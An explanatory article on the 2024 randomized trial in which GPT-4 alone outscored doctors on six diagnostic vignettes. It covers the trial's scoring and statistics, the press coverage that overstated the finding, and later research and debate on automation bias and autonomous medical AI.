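# How Adam Rodman's finding that a chatbot outscored doctors was reported and disputed

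## What did the 2024 trial test, and what did it find?

Adam Rodman is an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who studies how doctors reach a diagnosis and how computers might help them. He was a senior author on a randomized trial of whether a chatbot makes doctors better at diagnosis, which the journal JAMA Network Open published in October 2024.

The chatbot was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors reason better about a diagnosis with the chatbot than with only their usual reference tools, and found no clear improvement. They also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, and it scored higher than either group of doctors.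 That result was behind a New York Times headline about chatbots defeating doctors. GPT-4's scores are now dated, but the dispute over what they meant depends on how the trial worked.

### The doctors and the cases

The researchers recruited 50 US-licensed doctors through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia, and ran the sessions in late November and December 2023. Twenty-six were attendings (fully trained doctors) and 24 were residents (doctors still training in their specialty). Forty-four of the 50 worked in internal medicine, and the median doctor had three years in practice. The group was fairly junior and came from academic hospitals, so it was not representative of American doctors as a whole.

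Half of the doctors, 25 chosen at random, could use ChatGPT alongside conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, an online medical reference. The other 25 had only the conventional resources. Everyone had one hour to work through up to six cases and was told to put the quality of the answers ahead of finishing. The ChatGPT group got no training in writing prompts and no instructions on how, or how much, to use the chatbot. Goh and colleagues did this to mimic conditions in the many health systems that were already giving their doctors chatbots with little or no training.

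Each case was a clinical vignette, a summary that clinicians write and test-takers read instead of seeing the patient. The six came from a set of 105 described in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote the vignettes from actual patients to test four diagnostic programs then on the market. Researchers have used the set since the 1990s and have kept it unpublished so that nobody taking the test could know the cases beforehand. This matters even more for an LLM, which could repeat the answers if the cases were in its training data.

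Four doctors on the research team picked the cases. They wanted a range of medical problems and avoided exceedingly rare diseases and cases with an obvious answer. The team used six cases because nobody in pilot sessions had finished more than that in an hour. They also modernized the lab reports and replaced giveaway terms with descriptions, such as a purple, red, lacy rash for "livedo reticularis".

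### How the graders scored an answer

The researchers have published one of the six cases, and The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, summarizes it. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon (angioplasty) and gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired. Blood tests show new anemia and a buildup of waste products that the kidneys normally clear. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, which means that shards of cholesterol have broken off the plaque in his arteries and are blocking blood vessels elsewhere.

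Participants first had to list three possible diagnoses. For each one, they wrote down the findings that supported it and those that counted against it, including expected findings that were absent. Then they gave a final diagnosis, which was only a small part of the task, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. The researchers adapted this form from structured reflection, a technique from medical education in which doctors must weigh each possible diagnosis before settling on one.

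Suppose a doctor lists three possible diagnoses: cholesterol embolism, internal bleeding from the heparin, and narrowed leg arteries. Each plausible diagnosis earns a point. The doctor might support cholesterol embolism by citing the kidney results and the recent angioplasty, which can knock plaque loose, and might cite the anemia as evidence against it, because bleeding would explain the anemia more directly. These answers are an illustration and do not come from the trial's answer key. Each piece of evidence earns two points if it is completely correct and one if it is partly correct. "Cholesterol embolism" as the final diagnosis earns two points, while a plausible alternative, or a correct answer that is too vague, earns one. The full score breaks down as follows.

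| Part of the answer | Points available |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings in favor of each | 6 |
| Findings against each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** |

The trial paper's wording leaves the maximum score unclear, because the next steps could earn two points together or two points each. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a later paper from Rodman's group, describe up to two points for each of three steps, which would make the maximum 23. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), who reused the same vignettes and scoring in *From Tool to Teammate*, call it a 19-point scheme and give four points to the final diagnosis and next steps combined. In the trial's preprint, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues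 (2024) report medians of 73.7%, 76.3% and 92.1%, which also fit a 19-point maximum because they correspond to 14, 14.5 and 17.5 points.

The diagnostic reasoning score, the trial's main measure, is a percentage of points, not of cases diagnosed correctly. A doctor who correctly names cholesterol embolism but leaves the evidence-against boxes empty can score at most 13 out of 19 (68%), while one who fills in every box well but picks the wrong final diagnosis can still score 17 (89%). There is a case for scoring this way, since a lucky guess is not good reasoning and doctors have to justify their conclusions in a patient's notes. But a gap in scores may come from fuller written answers rather than more correct diagnoses.

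Jason Hom, Andrew Olson and Rodman, all doctors and co-authors of the trial, did the main grading. Two of them graded each answer independently, without knowing which group it came from, and met to discuss any pair of scores that differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for this kind of judgment but leaves some noise in the scores.

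### Doctors with and without the chatbot

The doctors completed 244 cases, 125 in the ChatGPT group and 119 in the other. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference of half a point on the 19-point scale. After adjusting for how hard each case was and for each doctor answering several, Goh and colleagues estimated the difference at 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8 and a P value of .60. That P value means that if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time.

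A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Roughly, it contains the effects that are compatible with the data. Here, those run from a small harm of 4 points (less than one mark out of 19) to a benefit of 8 points (about a mark and a half). The range easily includes an improvement of 5 points, but an improvement of 15 points, which would have brought the doctors close to GPT-4's own score, is well outside it.

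The researchers chose a sample large enough to give the trial a better than 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, so it would probably have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this point and warns that the result is not evidence that the two groups performed equally well. Another 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, likewise says the confidence interval is compatible with some benefit or some disadvantage. The trial paper's summary correctly says that the chatbot "did not significantly enhance" performance, but its discussion suggests that access alone will not improve doctors' reasoning in practice, which is a stronger claim than an interval reaching up to 8 points can support.

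Training level made no visible difference. The adjusted gain was 3 points among residents (−6 to 11) and half a point among attendings. The journal's interval for attendings, −9 to 1, cannot be right, because an interval of this kind should be centered on the estimate. The preprint gives −8.9 to 9.9, so the journal's figure looks like a typographical error.

The secondary results slightly favored the doctors with ChatGPT but were inconclusive. Those doctors spent a median of 519 seconds on each case, against 565 seconds for the others. The adjusted saving was 82 seconds, with an interval from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. On the final diagnosis alone, the ChatGPT group had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8, where 1 would mean no difference. When the researchers counted partly correct diagnoses as correct, the ratio rose to 1.9 (0.9 to 4.0). These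 two ratios are the closest to what most people mean by getting a diagnosis right, and they are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. The trial therefore does not show that ChatGPT did nothing for doctors' accuracy.

### GPT-4 on its own

The famous result came from an extra comparison, the LLM-alone arm. The researchers wrote a prompt over several drafts, following published advice on prompt design, and gave it to GPT-4 with each vignette and its questions. A doctor on the team entered the text but did not alter the answers. The team ran all six cases three times in separate sessions and mixed GPT-4's answers with the doctors' for blind grading.

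GPT-4's median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, or about three marks out of 19 (confidence interval 2 to 30, P = .03). Goh and colleagues call this an unexpected secondary result. They had classed the analysis as exploratory, meaning that it could suggest a finding but a further study would be needed to confirm it.

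The interval is very wide because there were only six cases and the chatbot counted as a single participant, which attempted each case three times. With so few cases, even a near-perfect score leaves the size of the lead very uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which scored a median of 97%. Its estimated lead over the doctors with conventional resources was larger, at 20 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, just including zero.

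The finding that GPT-4 scored high on these cases is better supported. When Everett and colleagues repeated the exercise with a customized GPT-4, a different prompt and different graders, the model's median was 89.5%, while doctors using conventional resources averaged 75%. This partly answers the worry that the 2024 trial's researchers graded their own study. But graders may still have recognized the chatbot's style, even with the names hidden. For a later experiment, Brodeur and colleagues converted all the answers into plain ranked lists of diagnoses because humans and LLMs write them so differently.

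The comparison was also uneven. The researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt in advance, whereas the doctors had the same model, an hour to work and no instruction in how to question it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompt may explain the gap. If so, the 92% score reflects GPT-4 used by people who had prepared carefully for this exact set of questions, and a doctor opening ChatGPT between patients should not expect to match it.

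Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs should diagnose patients without a physician's oversight. GPT-4 was given vignettes of patients whom clinicians had already interviewed and examined, and the clinicians had decided which facts mattered and written them up. The test also left out the setting in which a doctor treats a patient, which the researchers regard as fundamental to good decisions. It measured points on a rubric, so it would take broader clinical trials to find out whether higher scores help patients.

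## How did the New York Times and others report the result?

The trial's preprint went online in March 2024, seven months before the journal published the paper. In early October Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor at the University of Pennsylvania with a large following for his posts on AI, summarized it on social media. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Mollick in *Model this*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

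Mollick wrote that the doctors without GPT-4 "got 73% right", those with it got 77%, and GPT-4 alone got 92%. He added that the doctors "didn't want to listen to the AI." But the percentages were shares of rubric points, and the researchers had not measured what the doctors wanted. In their preprint, they suggested instead that the gap came from the prompt they had refined for GPT-4.

Mollick then reposted the summary with what Cowen called minor clarifications. He now described the 73% as a "score in diagnostic accuracy (a measure of diagnostic reasoning)", which is closer to what the trial measured. He also wrote that the doctors "didn't change their opinions", which is a milder claim, but the preprint had no data on that either. He changed GPT-4's score from 92% to 88%, and Cowen's post gives no reason. His figures for the doctors also differed slightly from the preprint's medians. The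 revised numbers may be averages of some kind, since 73 plus the preprint's adjusted lead of 15.5 points comes to about 88, but this is a guess.

Another blogger quoted more of the preprint's statistics but still got the result wrong. Healthcare Economist's *When should we trust AI more than physicians?*, an October 2 post that credits Mollick, reproduces the main results with their confidence intervals, then concludes that GPT-4 was "faster, and better than physicians alone". The times in the preprint are for doctors working with or without the chatbot, so they do not show how long GPT-4 took by itself.

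### The universities and the medical press

The journal version came out on October 28. The researchers' institutions mostly led with the trial's main result. UVA School of Medicine's *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024), a November 13 press release, opens with the finding that ChatGPT did not significantly improve doctors' accuracy. GPT-4's score on its own comes later, along with a warning that the chatbot would probably do less well in real life. According to the release, the researchers thought ChatGPT was still best used to augment doctors rather than replace them.

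The release described the trial less carefully, calling its diagnostic reasoning score "diagnostic accuracy". The university's Making of Medicine blog later reported GPT-4's median score as a "mean diagnostic accuracy of more than 92%". Andrew Parsons, a University of Virginia doctor and co-author of the trial, also said in the release that adding a doctor had "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy" while making the work more efficient. The trial tested the reverse, adding a chatbot to doctors, and its evidence on efficiency was inconclusive.

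The claim about efficiency probably goes back to the preprint, where Ethan Goh, the trial's first author, and colleagues suggested that faster work and better final diagnoses might be enough to justify using chatbots if later studies confirmed them. In the journal, they wrote instead that their data "did not confirm any differences in time spent solving cases." Yet Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that doctors with ChatGPT finished each case more than a minute faster on average. It said the finding needed further validation, but also quoted Goh as saying that "those time savings alone could justify" using the technology.

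The trade site HCPLive kept more of the qualifications than most outlets. Its report leads with the lack of benefit to doctors, quotes the researchers' warning against diagnosis without a physician's oversight, and gives the confidence interval for GPT-4's 16-point lead. But it prints the P value for that lead as .30 instead of .03, which makes a statistically significant result look as if it could easily be due to chance.

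### Kolata's article

Gina Kolata, a medical reporter, reversed the emphasis in her New York Times article *ChatGPT Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* (2024), which went online on November 17. It ran in print two days later, on page D4, as "A.I. Chatbots Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness". The plural broadened the claim, since the trial had tested one chatbot. The online subheading qualified the claim with the phrases "small study" and "medical case histories".

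On the day the Times printed the story, the Washington Post published one with nearly the opposite headline, *ChatGPT is little help for doctors in diagnosing diseases, study finds*. In it, Somasundaram (2024) asked whether a chatbot could help doctors diagnose better and answered, "Not really." Both headlines had a basis in the same paper. The Post's reflected the question the researchers had designed the trial to answer, while the Times's came from a comparison they had added.

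Kolata built her story around Rodman's surprise. She wrote that he had "confidently expected" chatbots to help doctors and that he "was wrong." He told her he "was shocked" that ChatGPT alone had done better. She drew two lessons from the trial, that doctors cling to their own diagnoses and that few know how to use a chatbot well. Both lessons came from Rodman and his co-author Jonathan Chen, who had read the doctors' chat logs. Kolata also reported Rodman's view that AI should serve as a "doctor extender", offering a second opinion, so the body of the article did not suggest that chatbots should replace doctors.

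Much of the rest of Kolata's article covers earlier attempts at computer diagnosis. In the 1970s, computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh tried to turn the reasoning of Jack Myers, a doctor famous for his diagnoses, into a program called INTERNIST-1. It covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,500 symptoms, and Rodman told Kolata that it probably did better than a human could on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. But entering a case took more than an hour, and its creators judged it not reliable enough for clinical use. About half a dozen diagnostic programs existed by the mid-1990s, but none became widely used. Chen credited ChatGPT's advantage to its chat interface, which lets a doctor paste in a whole case in ordinary language.

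INTERNIST-1 is a good reason for caution about the 2024 result, because it also did well on written cases but never became a working tool. Kolata used it mainly to show how far the technology had come. Her two outside experts did not assess the trial in the article. Andrew Lea, a historian of medicine, said that little is known about how doctors think, and Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error, said that people who think they are right tend to be overconfident.

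Kolata got most of the trial's design right. She described the 50 doctors, the six unpublished cases and the blind grading, and used the cholesterol embolism case to show the doctors' task. She also explained that the grades covered their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so readers who got that far could see that 76% was not the share of patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly.

She left out the confidence intervals, so readers could not tell that GPT-4's lead might be as small as 2 points or as large as 30. She also did not mention that the comparison was exploratory, that the researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt in advance, or that they warned against using LLMs for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, although the phrase "doctor extenders" suggests that doctors would stay involved. Omitting the warning matters most because the conclusion readers might most easily draw from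 the headline is that LLMs can diagnose patients on their own.

Kolata also gave GPT-4 an "average of 90 percent", while the paper reports a median of 92%. Hers might be a true average that the researchers supplied, although the 76% and 74% that she also calls averages are the paper's medians. The figure might instead come from adding the paper's 16-point lead to the control group's 74%. Whatever the explanation, it did not exaggerate GPT-4's score.

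A photo caption on a reposted copy of the Times page is harder to defend. It reads, in part, "But the chatbot alone outperformed all the doctors." The paper compares groups and does not rank individual doctors against GPT-4. Its figures also show overlapping scores, with a quarter of the answers from doctors with ChatGPT at about 87% or more and a quarter of GPT-4's answers at about 82% or less. The reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star has a different caption, which repeats the subheading about a small study.

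### How the story changed in retelling

Other outlets soon retold Kolata's article. KFF Health News' news digest *Small Study Finds ChatGPT Outperforms Docs At Diagnosing* moved the study's size into the headline. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-4 Beat Doctors at Diagnosing Illness, Study Finds* (2024) added a passage from the paper, including the researchers' view that access to an LLM alone will not improve doctors' reasoning. This restored the trial's main result, though the paper's wording was rather too confident.

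Newser's *ChatGPT Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* (2024) compared the trial with a study from the previous summer, in which a chatbot had correctly diagnosed fewer than half of 150 cases. Its writer joked that the bots "must have boned up on their diagnostics since". The two results are not comparable, because the earlier study counted correct diagnoses and the trial awarded points on a rubric. Nor does the trial show improvement since that summer, because GPT-4's score was already in the preprint that March.

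Quotations changed too. Chen told Kolata of the Times that "the chat interface is the killer app." Fox 29's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors in diagnostic accuracy, study reveals* quotes him as calling it "the game-changer," which keeps his meaning but not the wording in the Times.

Advisory Board's *Doctors vs. AI* (2025), a summary for health-care executives, drew on the Times, the Post and the paper. It reported a "median score of 90%" for ChatGPT, taking the median from the paper and the 90% from Kolata. It covered the trial's limits better than the Times did, including the warning about oversight and quoting Goh as saying that the researchers had prepared the information "in a way that doesn't mimic real life." Its two commentators, John League and Sarah Roller, also pointed out that the researchers had tailored GPT-4's prompt. They described a 2023 study in which doctors did benefit from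 an LLM adapted for diagnosis. The doctors' accuracy was 51.7% with the LLM, 44.4% with ordinary search engines and 36.7% unassisted.

The main versions of the scores compare as follows.

| Account | Doctors without ChatGPT | Doctors with ChatGPT | GPT-4 alone | Description of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 73.7% | 76.3% | 92.1% | Median diagnostic reasoning score |
| Mollick's first post, quoted by Marginal Revolution | 73% | 77% | 92% | Percentage "right" |
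| Mollick's revised post | 73% | 77% | 88% | Score in diagnostic accuracy |
| Journal paper by Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | Median diagnostic reasoning score |
| UVA School of Medicine | 73.7% | 76.3% | More than 92% | Median diagnostic accuracy |
| The New York Times | 74% | 76% | 90% | Average score |
| Advisory Board | 74% | 76% | 90% | Median score |

The differences in the numbers are small, and none changes the order of the three groups. The change from "reasoning score" to "accuracy" matters more, because readers could take it to mean that GPT-4 correctly diagnosed nine patients in ten.

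### From a news story to an argument for autonomous AI

In February 2025 the Times published an essay on the same theme by Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. In the passages that Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* reproduces, they write that "a growing body of research suggests that A.I. is outperforming doctors", even when doctors use it as a tool. They were describing a pattern across several studies, whereas Kolata had reported one small study. Still, they wanted medical training to cover both when doctors should rely on AI and when they should trust their own judgment.

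The two men also published a longer companion post, *When A.I. Alone Outperforms the Human-A.I. Partnership*, which lists several of the studies. One reader commented that the headline on the Times essay had put them off reading it. Another wanted a fuller treatment, and Topol replied that "we can only do so much with 900 words."

The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), another piece from the Times, appeared a year later. It opens with Chen using a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a dying patient. It then says, without introducing a study, that doctors already know chatbots are good at diagnosing, "better than many doctors, in fact". By February 2026 there was much more evidence for that than one trial of GPT-4.

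In August 2026, the JAMA opinion article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* cited the trial in its case for AI that works without doctors. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030, and they argue that doctors who supervise it may make the results worse.

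The argument depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI at a task, but when the AI was better, the joint results were worse than the AI's own. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the worse results partly to experts overriding good advice because they distrust algorithms. They also fear that doctors who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to check it.

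The Perspective uses the 2024 trial as its medical example. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for doctors, gives GPT-4's median score as 92% "on real patient cases", against 76% for physicians using the same model. The Times had not reported the paper's median. But "real patient cases" is a generous description of six edited vignettes. The comparison is also less well supported than it looks, because Goh and colleagues give no confidence interval for the gap between 92% and 76%, which the Perspective needs. Their discussion says GPT-4 did significantly better than both groups of doctors, but the estimate and interval they report compare it only with the doctors who had no chatbot.

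The authors also argue that many studies make AI look worse than it is because researchers test models without prompts or setup suited to the task. That complaint is reasonable in general but does not apply here, since GPT-4 had a carefully prepared prompt and the doctors did not. They also dismiss a less favorable analysis of 83 studies because 80 of those used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they cite a trial of a 2023 model themselves.

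The trial is only a small part of their evidence, however. They also cite OpenAI's later o3 model, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians on a subset of those cases. Discarding the 2024 trial would weaken their claim about AI itself less than their claim about doctors who use it.

Two of the four authors have a direct financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4 and o3, and has a stake in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings. These interests are a good reason to check how the argument uses its sources, though they do not make it wrong.

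Physicians' organizations reject the idea of taking doctors out of the loop. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decision making, and the American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Two days after the Perspective appeared, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported on a new AMA framework that keeps physicians central to care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" and answered no. This argument is about what doctors are for and does not dispute the test scores. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors.

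Other critics questioned the evidence. Topol, who had co-written the 2025 essay, objected that the studies did not come from real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, cited the vignettes in "the Stanford trial" as an example of cases that a human expert had assembled and checked before they were given to the model. The trial's researchers had stated essentially the same limitation in 2024.

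Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores may not help patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where an LLM improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

Robert Wachter, a physician who had criticized the Perspective, agreed that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered the point about prepared cases in Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, by citing a study of 461 real patient visits in which the AI questioned patients itself through an online chat. By their account, its treatment recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who saw the same patients and could read the AI's advice. That study is much closer to clinical practice than the six vignettes of 2024, but as they describe it, it did not measure how the patients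 fared.

Rodman and Parsons, who spoke for the trial in the 2024 press release, have since set out their position together. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their October commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that a doctor must be responsible for that decision, however accurate the AI becomes.

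## Why did access to the chatbot not help the doctors?

Doctors with ChatGPT scored only about 2 points higher than doctors without it, although the same model scored far higher when the researchers prompted it themselves. Rodman and Chen drew different explanations from the doctors' chat logs, and The Star's reprint of the Times article includes both.

Rodman said access did not help because doctors kept their own diagnosis after the chatbot suggested a different one. He said they "didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with." Laura Zwaan, the outside expert on diagnostic error, put this down to overconfidence.

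Chen thought access didn't help because the doctors underused the chatbot. He saw doctors treating ChatGPT like a search engine and asking narrow questions, such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer.

Both explanations can be true, but of different doctors. In the case of the man with cholesterol embolism, a doctor who asks ChatGPT only whether heparin can cause anemia never learns what it would diagnose, so has no diagnosis to override. Another doctor might use the chatbot fully by pasting in the whole case, but reject its diagnosis of cholesterol embolism and stay with internal bleeding.

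The two doctors need different help. Goh and colleagues suggest two remedies that would suit the doctor who under-uses the chatbot: lessons in prompting, or software that sends the model the whole case with a prepared prompt. Neither would do much for the doctor who has read the right answer and rejected it. A more promising idea for the second doctor, from the same paper, is a chatbot that points out findings that do not fit the diagnoses under consideration.

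### What the trial's data can confirm

Technical problems lost three transcripts from the ChatGPT group, but the other 22 doctors had all used the chatbot, which rules out the explanation that the doctors ignored it altogether. Goh and colleagues do not report how many doctors pasted in a whole case, how often they rejected a suggestion, or how often they were right to reject it. They also did not measure the doctors' confidence, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause of the small gain.

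Rodman and Chen had read the logs, so their accounts have some evidence behind them. But the logs record only what a doctor typed and what the chatbot answered, not why the doctor wrote down something else. The doctor may have been stubborn, skimmed a long answer, or had a good objection. A later trial paper, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, treats it as an open question whether doctors would change a first decision after AI advice.

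If under-use was the main problem, doctors who already knew chatbots well should have gained more from access. Among doctors who used chatbots more than once a month, those given ChatGPT scored 5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval −7 to 16). Among less frequent users, the difference was −0.5 points (−8 to 7). The direction fits Chen's explanation, but the more experienced subgroup had only 21 doctors, nine of them with ChatGPT, and its interval includes a sizeable loss. Even a real gain of 5 points would have closed less than a third of GPT-4's 16-point lead.

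A more direct test counted against the explanation that doctors under-used the chatbot. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, researchers sorted doctors' chat logs from two randomized trials by how much of each case the doctor had entered. Doctors pasted in the whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote their own summary or typed short queries. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches, and none of the four was associated with higher scores.

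This fits poorly with Chen's account, since the doctors who pasted in everything should have received the model's best answers. But the comparison has weaknesses. The doctors chose their own approach, so those who pasted in a case may have been the ones who found it hardest. A whole case followed by a casual question also differs from the prompt that the 2024 researchers had refined over several drafts.

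### The same model did help with treatment decisions

At almost the same time, the group ran a second trial, on management, which means deciding what to do for a patient. Suppose a scan happens to find a 2-centimeter lump in a patient's lung. The right step might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeat scans if the patient has a short time to live. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, describes how 92 doctors worked through five such cases, receiving the information in stages.

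The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, against 35.7% for those with conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. These doctors also had little training in using the model, so doctors can sometimes benefit from it without lessons in prompting.

The type of decision does not easily explain the contrast. A doctor can add the chatbot's suggestions to a treatment plan without giving anything up, but has to abandon their own diagnosis to accept the chatbot's. Yet the doctors with GPT-4 also did better on the questions about diagnosis within the management cases, by 12 points (3 to 21). The two trials may not disagree much in any case, because a true gain of 5 points would fit well inside both main intervals.

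Answer length may be another cause, though neither Rodman nor Chen mentioned it to the Times. In the management trial, longer answers scored higher, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). In the diagnosis trial, a doctor could also have agreed with all of GPT-4's analysis and still lost points by writing down less of the evidence.

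Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the rubric that produced their higher scores took no points off for wrong answers. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little between the groups. With GPT-4, 4.2% of responses had a high likelihood of harm and 8.5% had a medium likelihood, compared with 2.9% and 11.4% without it.

### When deferring helps and when it harms

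If the problem is that doctors override the chatbot, they could trust it more. Whether that helps depends on how often the doctor and the chatbot are each right, and on whether doctors can tell which is right when they disagree. More trust also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

In this invented example, a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right. The table shows what happens with a chatbot that gets 80 right and with one that gets 60 right.

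| | Chatbot right in 80 cases | Chatbot right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 50 |
| Only the chatbot right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |
| **Score if the doctor never defers** | 70 | 70 |
| **Score if the doctor always defers** | 80 | 60 |
| **Score if the doctor picks the right side in two-thirds of disagreements** | 80 | 70 |
| **Score if the doctor always picks the right side** | 90 | 80 |

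A doctor who always defers to the better chatbot gains 10 cases, and one who always defers to the worse chatbot loses 10. To beat the better chatbot, a doctor has to choose correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's in more than two-thirds of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who cannot do that would get better results by deferring every time, which is the main argument for autonomous AI. But a doctor often does not know whether they are using the better or the worse chatbot, because a model that does well on one kind of case may do badly on another.

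A 2026 experiment measured how often doctors changed their minds, which the 2024 trial did not count. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own.

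These doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. So the doctors overrode good advice, as Rodman described, in about a third of the cases where it would have helped. They also made the opposite error, giving up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where only CORA was wrong.

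These doctors did better with CORA than without it. But the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored roughly 5 points higher if they had always deferred to it.

The citations made the doctors more likely to trust CORA, whether its answer was right or wrong. When they judged that at least one source supported a correct answer from CORA, they adopted it 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, but the difference is large enough that citations shouldn't be assumed to protect doctors from mistakes.

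### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that found automation bias among 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were also misled, though less often, with rates of 82.3% and 45.5%.

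Researchers did the same thing with ChatGPT in a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% of each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

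The doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for those given sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. The course evidently did not fully protect them. But the researchers chose to put errors in half the cases. Every doctor also had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

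Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake of giving the AI's output too little weight. Rajpurkar's team found that, on average, AI assistance did not help 227 radiologists read chest X-rays better, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report of a talk he gave, attributes this to such "automation neglect". Assistance worked best when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar's result is the closest parallel to Rodman's reading of the logs, and it comes from a much larger group of doctors.

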